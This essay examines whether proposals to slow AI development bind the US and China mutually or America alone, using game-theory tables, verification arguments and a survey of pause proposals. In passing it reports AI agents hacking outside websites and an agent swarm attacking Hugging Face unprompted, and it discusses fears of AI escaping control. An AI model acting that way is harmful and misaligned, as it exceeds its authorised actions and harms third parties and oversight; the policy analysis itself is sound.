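# Mutual AI restraint and the unilateral disarmament objection

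## What are mutual and one-sided AI restraint?

Mutual AI restraint means limits on AI development that bind rival powers at the same time, where each side has to comply only as long as the other does. The rivals are nearly always the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable AI systems. Proposals for mutual limits can be mistaken for proposals that one side stop alone. Suppose a researcher proposes that both countries stop training more powerful models for a year, that each admit the other's inspectors to its data centers, and that either may start again if it catches the other cheating. A former official might reply, "Then China wins," as if only the United States would stop.

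But the researcher had asked China to stop too. The official may believe, perhaps correctly, that China would cheat or never sign, but the reply states neither belief. Without one of them, it applies to a different plan, in which America stops and China continues. Critics sometimes call that plan "unilateral disarmament", a Cold War phrase for giving up weapons without waiting for the enemy to do the same.

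Three separate questions distinguish mutual from one-sided restraint: whom the limit binds, whether the duty depends on what anyone else does, and whether anyone checks compliance.

One-sided (or unilateral) restraint is a limit that one country or company adopts whatever its rivals do. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, both companies stopped training their new models for a time and largely restarted once they had strengthened their own safeguards. These pauses are an example of one-sided restraint because, in that account, neither their start nor their end depended on what a Chinese lab was doing.

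Under mutual restraint, a breach by one side frees the other. Conditional restraint is a looser category that includes both limits that start only if others accept them and limits that lapse if others do not follow. Suppose the United States announces that it will cap training runs from June, provided China has signed the same cap by then. If China refuses, the United States has given up nothing. But if the United States caps its own labs today and says the cap will lapse in six months unless China joins, the restraint is one-sided in practice for those six months. A worry about falling behind is then partly justified, but only for up to six months' worth of delay.

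Verification, which is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement, is a separate matter from whether restraint is mutual or one-sided. Two governments can promise each other restraint without any inspections, and a company acting alone can still let outsiders inspect it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, without waiting for any competitor.

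Whether restraint is mutual also depends on whether the parties are companies or countries. A pact among all the American labs would be mutual between the companies but one-sided between the United States and China, so "coordinated" and "unilateral" may both be accurate descriptions of it.

### Pause, moratorium, pacing, ban

Everyday words for slowing AI, such as "pause", give little indication of whether the restraint is mutual or one-sided. The July pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were each company's own decision about its training runs. A month earlier, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (Pigman, 2026) had used the same word for a worldwide measure. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down together, and the company warned that if one developer stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead. The headline included the word "global", but it didn't indicate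 whether Anthropic would stop if others refused, or who would check compliance.

"Moratorium" has a more official ring and is no more exact. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy institute, describes the open letter that thousands of scientists and technology leaders signed in March 2023 as a call for a "six-month moratorium" on developing advanced models. That phrase supplies a length and a rough target. A reader who knows only the phrase cannot tell whether Chinese labs had to stop as well, or whether anyone was to inspect them. (The letter's own text was fuller: it addressed all AI labs and asked for a pause that outsiders could verify.)

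"Pacing", the favored term in 2026, means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Amodei writes that under pacing, model training and technical progress continue while companies take adequate time to make their models safe. But the term doesn't specify who sets the pace. That is Karpf's main complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), where he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. In Amodei's plan alone, the term covers measures ranging from a commitment by one company to coordination with authoritarian governments.

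The word "ban" doesn't always make clear who would be restrained. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with a letter in which the company's technology chief says that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". The remark is about open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. It doesn't specify whether the ban would have covered Chinese models, American ones or both. A US ban on Chinese models would restrain a rival's sales, whereas a ban on American releases would restrain American developers.

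Even a pronoun can leave it unclear whether restraint is mutual or one-sided. The meaning of the title *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a podcast episode from the Washington research institute Brookings, depends on who "we" are. If "we" means Americans, the obvious worry is losing, but if it also includes the Chinese, the question is whether both sides would keep their word.

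### What a slowdown would limit

Proposals to slow AI generally aim to limit the development of new, stronger models, not the use of existing chatbots.

Engineers train a model by feeding enormous amounts of text and other data through a network and repeatedly adjusting its weights until it performs well. For a leading model, this takes many thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. Running a finished model, called inference, uses those weights unchanged to answer a question or carry out a task. Inference takes little computing per answer but a great deal across a billion answers. If a country stopped training, its programmers, hospitals and armed forces would therefore keep using the models it had already built, but it would not develop new ones.

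Chips are a second thing to limit, since no lab can train a leading model without a great many of them. A Brookings comparison of American and Chinese AI strategies explains that American data centers now hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and draw gigawatts of power, while Chinese labs are short of computing power, partly because they lack capital and partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Those export controls slow AI development in China, but they are neither mutual nor one-sided restraint, because the United States is using them to slow a rival rather than limiting itself.

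Another concern is automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. Connor Martin, a fellow quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, warns that if models become more capable than the people who design and train them, people will lose the ability to impose their will on the models. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort on automated AI development. They wanted the technical and governance tools to steer its pace but did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

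Automated research blurs the division between training a model and running one. When an AI agent writes code and designs experiments for its successor, the chips are running a finished model, so a cap on large training runs would not directly limit this work. This may be why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists "speed limits" on self-improvement as a separate principle for legislation, alongside testing and audits.

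### The American lead at the end of 2026

The United States is ahead, by about three months on the most current public estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses AI model scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure how long ago a publicly available proprietary model matched today's best open-weight model. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

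The gap depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release. The comparison also leaves out Chinese models whose weights are not public and anything that labs in either country have not released. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private.

Other estimates put China further behind. The US government's AI testing center placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in an April evaluation (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The estimates differ partly because some are older. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 came out in July and beat leading American models in front-end coding tests,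 which undercut what Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes as a comfortable belief in Washington that China was six to 12 months behind.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on its private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. A lead in general ability can also hide a larger lead in a particular skill. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the strongest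 models managed about 20 times. Three months is a fair estimate of the gap in general ability between public models, but it is probably too small for hacking, which many security officials care about most.

The United States leads China by far more in AI spending and data centers than in model performance. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, by Brookings' count, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. Stanford's annual AI Index, as MeriTalk (2026) reports, counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The same index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model in March, so China has stayed close with far fewer resources.

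### Why some want a slowdown and others fear one

The main argument for slowing down AI is that it would give researchers more time. Amodei says two developments in 2026 persuaded him. AI began to speed up AI development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being told to. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over much of the internet. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would let researchers study the current ones and greatly reduce the risk. Martin also cites the risk of deliberate misuse, pointing to Anthropic's report that users had tried to get help with research that could aid in building bioweapons.

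People who fear a slowdown often argue that if AI is going to be this powerful, it matters enormously who has it first. Fortune (2023) reported that critics of regulation already thought competition with China made slowing down too risky. President Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, replied that a car with brakes can be driven faster. The small American lead adds to the fear. If American labs alone stopped for six months, a three-month lead would become a deficit of about three months, assuming Chinese labs kept up their speed without an American model to chase.

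The US lead can also be a reason for caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes Amodei's answer to the worry about China: the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. On this argument, precautions can use up some of the lead, but by Raschka's figures the lead is small.

A hawkish objection is an objection to slowing AI that rests on rivalry with China or another adversary. The label describes the basis of the argument, not its tone or quality. Many objections are not hawkish. For example, The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". Someone could accept that argument even if China had no AI industry. People who support a slowdown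 can also hold hawkish premises. Amodei wants a slowdown, and he also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

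## Why is an objection to stopping alone no objection to stopping together?

One hawkish objection to slowing AI is "If we stop, China wins." People who make this objection are comparing a different pair of possible futures than people who propose mutual restraint. The table below scores each future for the United States from 0 (terrible) to 100 (excellent). The scores are illustrative, and for most purposes only their order matters.

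| US score (illustrative) | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 70 | 10 |
| **US races** | 80 | 40 |

"If we stop, China wins" is a claim about the right-hand column, where China races whatever the United States does. There the United States gets 40 by racing and 10 by stopping, so it should race. Supporters of a mutual pause can accept that reasoning, which is sound, because they are asking China to stop too. They are comparing 70, where both countries stop, with 40, where both race. Lowering the 10 for stopping alone, by any amount, would not change that comparison.

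The 10 matters again if the agreement breaks down. If China signs and then secretly keeps training, the United States is in the top right-hand cell while believing it is in the top left-hand one. Working out how likely this must be before a deal stops being worthwhile is a separate calculation that needs other numbers besides the 10.

Officials have overlooked mutual restraint before. A 1903 British army memo, quoted in a footnote in Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, and Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone did. If both built, the railways would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memo's author favored building. Jervis, an American political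 scientist, points out that the author never mentioned the option of neither side building, "strongly biasing the analysis". Without any railways, Britain might have had much the same balance with Russia and kept its money.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number representing the intensity of the rivalry. By this formula, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure because its rival keeps improving. If both countries give up the same amount of capability, their security doesn't change when the multiplier is 1. Both become more secure when it is above 1 and slightly less secure when it is below 1. The paper itself concludes that countries acting separately will settle for less safety than would be best for the world, which is a reason to want an agreement if they can get one.

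### Three games with the same worst outcome

No government can choose between 70 and 40 by itself, because Washington picks only the row and Beijing only the column. If China restrains itself, America gets 80 by racing and only 70 by keeping its word, so even a government that likes the agreement has a reason to cheat on it. If China's scores mirror America's, China has the same reason. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced.

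Changing a single score is enough to change the game.

| US score (illustrative) | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| US races alone | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Both restrain themselves | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Both race | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| US restrains itself alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the stag hunt, racing alone is worth only 60, perhaps because a country with no competitors could still lose control of what it builds. The game is named after a story by Rousseau, in which hunters who stay at their posts will trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. All the hunters prefer the stag, but they may still end up eating rabbit if they don't trust each other to stay.

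In deadlock, mutual restraint is worth only 30, less than a race, so no agreement is worth signing, even one that China would fully honor. An American might score the outcomes this way after concluding that AI will bring huge benefits at little risk, or that the United States will win. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that when catastrophe is unlikely enough, the race can be a deadlock for the favorite but not for the other side. Since the United States is ahead, a hawk could use this point to build a serious case against mutual restraint without mentioning cheating.

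Stopping alone scores 10 in all three games, the worst outcome in each. So proving that stopping alone would be a disaster does not show which game America is in. It could be a stag hunt, where a deal is worth having and neither side wants to break it first; a prisoner's dilemma, where a deal is worth having but needs policing; or a deadlock, where there is nothing to negotiate.

Stopping alone need not be the worst outcome in every game. Jervis describes "Chicken", in which a total breakdown of cooperation is so bad that each side would rather let the other exploit it. The physicist Arthur Compton took roughly this view of the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the risk. For anyone who feels that way about a race to build AI, "If we stop, China wins" fails even as an argument against stopping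 alone. Few supporters of a mutual pause need to hold this view.

### Which game is the AI race?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. People who want America to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and base their case on them.

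If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, they reason, China would have grounds to attack the American project before it finished. If the technology arrived in a leap big enough to give a decisive advantage, engineers would have very little time to learn to control it, and losing control of a system that could beat any army would be catastrophic. Even if the engineers kept control, whoever commanded the system would hold the same overwhelming power over other Americans, which is hard to reconcile with defending democracy. A rational state would want to avoid a race that leads to war, runaway AI or dictatorship.

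In their table, mutual cooperation is worth 10 and mutual racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0. (The printed version swaps the last two figures, which would make cooperation the better choice even against a racer and contradict the text.) The argument depends on the 10, which in turn depends on accepting that the dangers are large. A hawk can reject that, but would then be disputing the value of mutual restraint, which is what an objection to a mutual deal should address.

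Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing does make sense. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that building superintelligence ends in loss of control, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, which they consider equally bad. They will build it, since 10% is less than 20%. But the purpose of an agreement is to lower the chance that China builds it if America holds back. A treaty that cut that chance to 5% would reverse the decision, even if American leaders still considered that outcome just as bad.

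Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, weigh the advantage of arriving first against a cost that both countries bear if either one rushes. Suppose arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second is worth 20. Two countries that make the same choice have even chances of arriving first, but a cautious country facing one that rushes has a one-in-four chance. Rushing against a cautious rival then adds 20 points of expected benefit. If the shared cost of rushing is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 20, they are in a stag hunt, a coordination game in which mutual caution is stable once both expect it.

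The essay on LessWrong has a simpler rule. In it, a lone racer either wins or causes a catastrophe, and racing alone stops being attractive once the chance of catastrophe passes a threshold. That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, so arguing that a Chinese victory would be horrific cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

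Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate two thresholds for each country, one for pausing if the rival pauses and another for pausing while the rival races. Both depend on how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would be, compared with how good it would be to win safely. The example here assumes two evenly matched countries, a winner that gets everything and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty the paper plots. By the paper's formulas, each country should match the other's pause if uncontrolled superintelligence would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. To justify pausing alone, it would have to be about 8.9 times as bad. Between those two ratios, neither country should pause alone, but each should pause if the other does.

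### Objections to the models

These figures depend on the models' assumptions, as the modelers acknowledge. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries face the same payoffs and agree about the risks. In their model, mutual rushing is always worse than mutual caution, because both lead to the same even contest and rushing also lowers each country's payoff. Deadlock therefore cannot arise in the model, so its results are not evidence against deadlock in the real world. Roussel and colleagues have two countries make one all-or-nothing decision. Real governments could slow down partly and revise the choice every few months, and a president might care more about the next election than about the model's payoffs.

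Whether a model predicts cooperation depends heavily on which benefits and risks it includes. A commenter under the LessWrong essay questions the idea that catastrophe must outweigh victory. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever, and would then accept a much higher risk. On the other side, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that including the accumulating risks of misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

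The broadest criticism is also an older one. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements with no authority above them. That seems right, and it should make anyone wary of claiming that the AI race simply is one game or another. It weakens the point about the first table much less, because that point requires only that "both stop" and "only we stop" be different outcomes, which is clear without a model.

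### Why fear of exploitation is a reason to inspect

How bad it would be to stop alone affects how much trust the two countries need, though it doesn't determine which game they are in. Jervis thinks fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma most strongly. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today may chase the rabbit even though he prefers venison and trusts his friends, while a well-fed hunter can wait and see. Jervis sees the same difference in the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. They disagreed about how bad it would be to stop alone, which is the 10 in the first table.

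Suppose a hawk thinks 10 is far too high, and that a secret Chinese breakout would be fatal for America. That is an excellent reason to demand inspectors, early warning and the right to restart immediately, but not a reason to refuse to discuss them. Anyone who dreads the top right-hand cell should want to find out as soon as possible whether America is in it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) similarly argues that the rivals' shared fear of falling behind each other makes a mutual agreement worth having.

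In a stag hunt, inspection works mainly by reassuring each side that the other is still cooperating. Jervis suggests dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that each side can check on the other before continuing and loses little if the other has cheated. Two countries might pause AI development for a month at a time. Katzke and Futerman add that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be enough, since neither side wants to be the first to break the deal.

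In a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors have to deter cheating. By the scores above, a country that cheats successfully gets 80, one that is caught in time goes back to an ordinary race and gets 40, and one that keeps the agreement gets 70. If the chance of being caught in time is one in four, cheating also averages 70 and is no better than complying. Gan does the same calculation with different assumed payoffs and gets 32%. At that rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. A government that wanted to be safe, not just to make cheating unprofitable, would need a much higher chance of detection. In Gan's model, the time left to respond also shrinks as computing power grows during the pause.

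A hawk can fairly object that inspection has drawbacks. Political scientists have found that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets, which is one reason arms treaties are rare. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general, where civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, but expect it to be less of a problem for giant superintelligence projects. Jervis warns that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a rival won't become aggressive later. He also warns against mistaking an aggressor for a state that only fears for its security, as Britain did with Hitler's Germany. An American who sees China as a similar aggressor has an argument against a mutual deal, but that argument needs evidence about China, which "If we stop, China wins" does not provide.

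### Alexander's complaint

The best-known criticism of confusing a mutual pause with a unilateral one is *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a short comic dialogue published in March 2026 by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. A Supporter proposes a verifiable agreement with China that both countries could enforce. An Opponent answers that America can't pause unilaterally because China would destroy it. The Supporter explains that the pause would be mutual, but the Opponent repeats the same answer until someone cuts the microphone.

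The Supporter volunteers objections that the Opponent could have made: China might not agree to a pause, China might sign and then cheat, or a pause might sacrifice AI's benefits or damage businesses that rely on today's chatbots. To the first, the Supporter replies that China is losing the race and so has more to gain from a pause. The Supporter is happy to debate any of these objections, and finally protests that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!", quoting the campaign group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, who all call for an international or conditional one.

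Many readers thought it was itself a straw man. One doubted that any debate had ever gone like that. Alexander replied that about 80% of the articles he had read against pausing followed the pattern, though this was an impression rather than a count. Another reader argued that the two best-known calls to pause, the 2023 open letter and a later statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, never explicitly ask for an international agreement. If so, some opponents may have misread a proposal that was unclear on this point.

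A sharper reply concerned what supporters would do if China refused. One commenter suspected from their rhetoric that many would rather pause alone than not pause at all. Unilateral restraint would then be their second choice, and critics can fairly ask about that. But the commenter was guessing at motives, and supporters can answer by saying in advance what happens if China refuses.

Other readers supplied the premises that the fictional Opponent had left out. Some said China would start cheating after a few years, or would use the pause to catch up in chipmaking. One expected both governments to sign, negotiate deliberately weak monitoring and carry on in secret. These are objections to a mutual agreement, so at least some people who resist a pause are thinking of a mutual one.

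Zvi Mowshowitz, who does not favor pausing yet either, thought the dialogue was a mostly accurate picture of how these debates go. He described opponents as repeatedly denying the premise, asserting that an agreement isn't feasible and then refusing to discuss whether it might be. This charge differs slightly from Alexander's, because someone who calls an agreement unfeasible has at least made a claim about it, however poorly they defend it, while Alexander's Opponent never makes one.

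### Straw man or unstated premise?

The reply "They want us to stop while China races ahead" is a straw man because it misdescribes a plan under which China stops too. The misdescription is worse if someone has already corrected the speaker, and the Supporter does so repeatedly.

A speaker who understands the plan but expects it to fail may say "China wins" as short for "China would sign, cheat and win." The unstated premise, that China would sign and then cheat, is what makes the objection apply to a mutual agreement. People leave out premises they think are obvious, and in Washington the belief that China would cheat may seem too obvious to state. But a premise goes untested while it is unstated. Once the speaker states it, others can ask how China would hide a large training run, or how quickly America could restart.

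It is often impossible to tell from a single sentence which of these is happening. It can help to look at what the speaker has argued elsewhere, or to ask, "And if China stopped as well?" A speaker with an unstated premise will usually state it in reply, while one who just repeats that America mustn't stop alone is attacking a straw man. If the proposal really was for America to stop alone, the objection applies and the speaker has made no mistake.

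### Four questions for any objection

1. What was the speaker responding to? It may have been a mutual plan, a one-sided plan, or just the word "pause".
2. Does the reply assume that the rival carries on?
3. Does it mention an agreement, even to say that one would fail?
4. Would it still hold if the rival stopped too?

An official who answers a proposal for joint inspections with "Then China wins" assumes that China would carry on, even though the proposal is for both sides to stop. The objection fails if China stops too. Unless the official has explained elsewhere why China would carry on despite an agreement, the reply confuses stopping together with stopping alone.

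An objection can survive a "no" to the last question. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments quoted in the LessWrong essay, warns that a rival could build advanced AI in secret and win before anyone could retaliate. That danger would vanish if the rival really stopped. But Ash also says that compliance with a treaty would be "near-impossible to enforce", which is a reason to doubt that the rival would stop. His objection then depends on whether he is right about enforcement. For Zuckerberg's objection about values, the answer to the last question is clearly "yes".

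## Which slowdown proposals are mutual and which are one-sided?

The Supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* objects that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. In March 2026 that fairly described the best-known campaigns, which ask for a treaty. By December it was harder to defend, because a US senator had called for an immediate pause and a prominent forecasting group wanted the United States to stop first and negotiate afterward. Alexander himself was arguing with people who thought AI companies should stop alone.

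The table sorts the main proposals. Its last column concerns only the United States and China.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Condition | Checks | Mutual between the US and China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's treaty | Countries that join | Starts by treaty | For the treaty to settle | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban | All countries | Starts by treaty | International enforcement | Yes |
| Draft agreement, November 2025 | The US, China and as many others as possible | Starts when the US and China agree | Chip tracking and monitoring, interviews | Yes |
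| AI employees' letter, July 2026 | Nobody yet | Seeks an international effort | Seeks new tools | In aim |
| Amodei's step 1, embedded evaluators | Anthropic | None | The evaluators themselves | No, but it is not a slowdown |
| Step 2, coordination among democracies | AI companies in democracies | Companies agree, with government help | Embedded evaluators | No |
| Step 3, global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Both sides agree | Unsettled | Yes |
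| US pause first, then talks | American developers | Starts at once, ends if talks fail | A deal would add them | Only if a deal follows |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Developers under US law | Starts as US law | US government | Arguably not |
| Data center moratoriums | Builders in one country | Start as domestic law | Domestic regulators | No |
| Slotkin's pause | American developers, builders and chip sellers | Starts immediately | New oversight committee in Congress | No |

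### The treaty proposals

PauseAI wants a treaty, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques would lead to human extinction. On that view, superintelligence is dangerous no matter who builds it, so an American pause would only postpone the danger if China kept building.

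*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) sets out a legal text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of the executive council that runs the agreement. The coalition would then recruit as many other countries as it could, with sanctions for holdouts if necessary.

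The draft would ban training runs that take more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 1% of that limit and the limit itself would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. The draft also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify, since better algorithms would let a small training run produce a more capable model. People could keep using the AI they already have. Each government would have ways to check the other's chips for itself, because the drafters assume that neither will trust the other.

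The drafters agree with the hawks that China would race ahead if the United States paused alone. They write that if only cautious actors stop, everyone else will keep going, and they estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They think even a deal between the United States and China would last only a couple of years if nobody enforced it on other countries. The six-month figure dates from 2025, and Raschka's estimate of a three-month lead in December 2026 would shorten it.

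The drafters' own list of drawbacks gives critics better objections. The agreement would give up beneficial AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaking secrets during verification and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. It also "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI." A common ceiling on new training would remove much of the benefit of having more chips than China, so hawks are right that America would lose its lead under the agreement. The drafters accept that loss because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They also say that the halt might last for decades and that governments do not yet have the political will for it. Someone could reject the plan on any of these grounds while recognizing that it is mutual.

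### The employees' letter

The letter that AI company employees signed in July had more than 1,300 signatures when the Institute for Progress (IFP) analyzed it. IFP is a Washington think tank that generally favors faster technological progress. It quotes the signers as wanting the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research.

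That request is for an international effort in which nobody would give anything up at the start, so "unilateral disarmament" is the wrong term for it.

IFP complains that the letter is vague. Many different policies could count as "pacing", and the letter doesn't specifically justify its claims that companies are close to automating AI research and that doing so would be dangerous. IFP takes both claims seriously but finds much better evidence for the first. In its own version of pacing, analysts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI.

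This plan is conditional on a level of danger, not on what China does, so an American company could cross a threshold and have to shift resources while its Chinese rivals carried on. To limit that problem, IFP says that policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and it recommends tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to give the United States more time. It also wants Washington to use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. A government could quote the employees' letter in support of either a mutual agreement or a purely American policy, and the hawkish objection would be fair only against the purely American policy.

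### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his plan in September 2026 as three steps. Anthropic has adopted only the first unilaterally, so critics who call the plan one-sided need to say which step they mean.

The one step that Anthropic took alone is to bring in embedded evaluators, teams from outside organizations such as METR, which tests AI models. They would check that the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its training methods produce models that behave as intended. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's own staff. This step does not slow anything by itself, because a company could let evaluators in and still train models as fast as its chips allowed, but Amodei thinks it is the key to verifying any later promise to go slower.

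In the second step, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" AI progress. Amodei says some of this would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The restraint would be mutual among these companies but would not extend to Chinese ones, so a hawk can fairly ask what would happen to the American lead.

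Amodei argues that coordinated pacing, together with measures that slow China, could preserve the American lead. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for the United States to maintain its export controls, and Mowshowitz notes that it backs three bills for this purpose, which cover chip security among other things. It is uncertain whether those measures would slow Chinese labs as much as pacing would slow American ones. Someone who doubts that they would is disagreeing with Amodei about the facts, not misreading him.

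The third step is mutual. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and would take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously. The follow-up essay names China as the partner. Asking China to cooperate while denying it advanced chips creates some tension, but this step does not require the United States to slow down alone. Amodei also says that the steps need not come in order, so someone can support the third without waiting for the second or even wanting it.

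The November essay adds proposals for American legislation. The most specific is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, during which it could not use that model to improve future ones. This would bind American developers whatever China did. Amodei nevertheless rejects "stopping or pausing", which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

By then, according to Amodei, Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, highlights the passage in which he explains the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and to protect its weights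 better against theft. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Unlike the evaluators, this was a real one-sided slowdown, but a small one. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic has also promised to try a 14-day version of the waiting period. If the company kept that up as AI took over more of its research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60-to-90-day version would delay it by about two months, and would delay the automation of nearly all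 white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but "disarmament" still seems a poor description of what Anthropic has done so far.

### Stopping first and negotiating afterward

The AI Futures Project wants more than Amodei does. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. A slowdown in one country therefore wouldn't be enough, and the United States will probably need an international agreement.

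Lifland's position sounds similar to MIRI's, and Lifland names the MIRI draft as one of the deals worth seeking. But while the draft starts when the United States and China agree, Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that America is serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down by other means.

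Some serious people want America to stop first. The hawkish objection applies to their proposed pause until the two countries reach a deal, but not to the agreement Lifland hopes will follow or to the fallback, in which America resumes racing.

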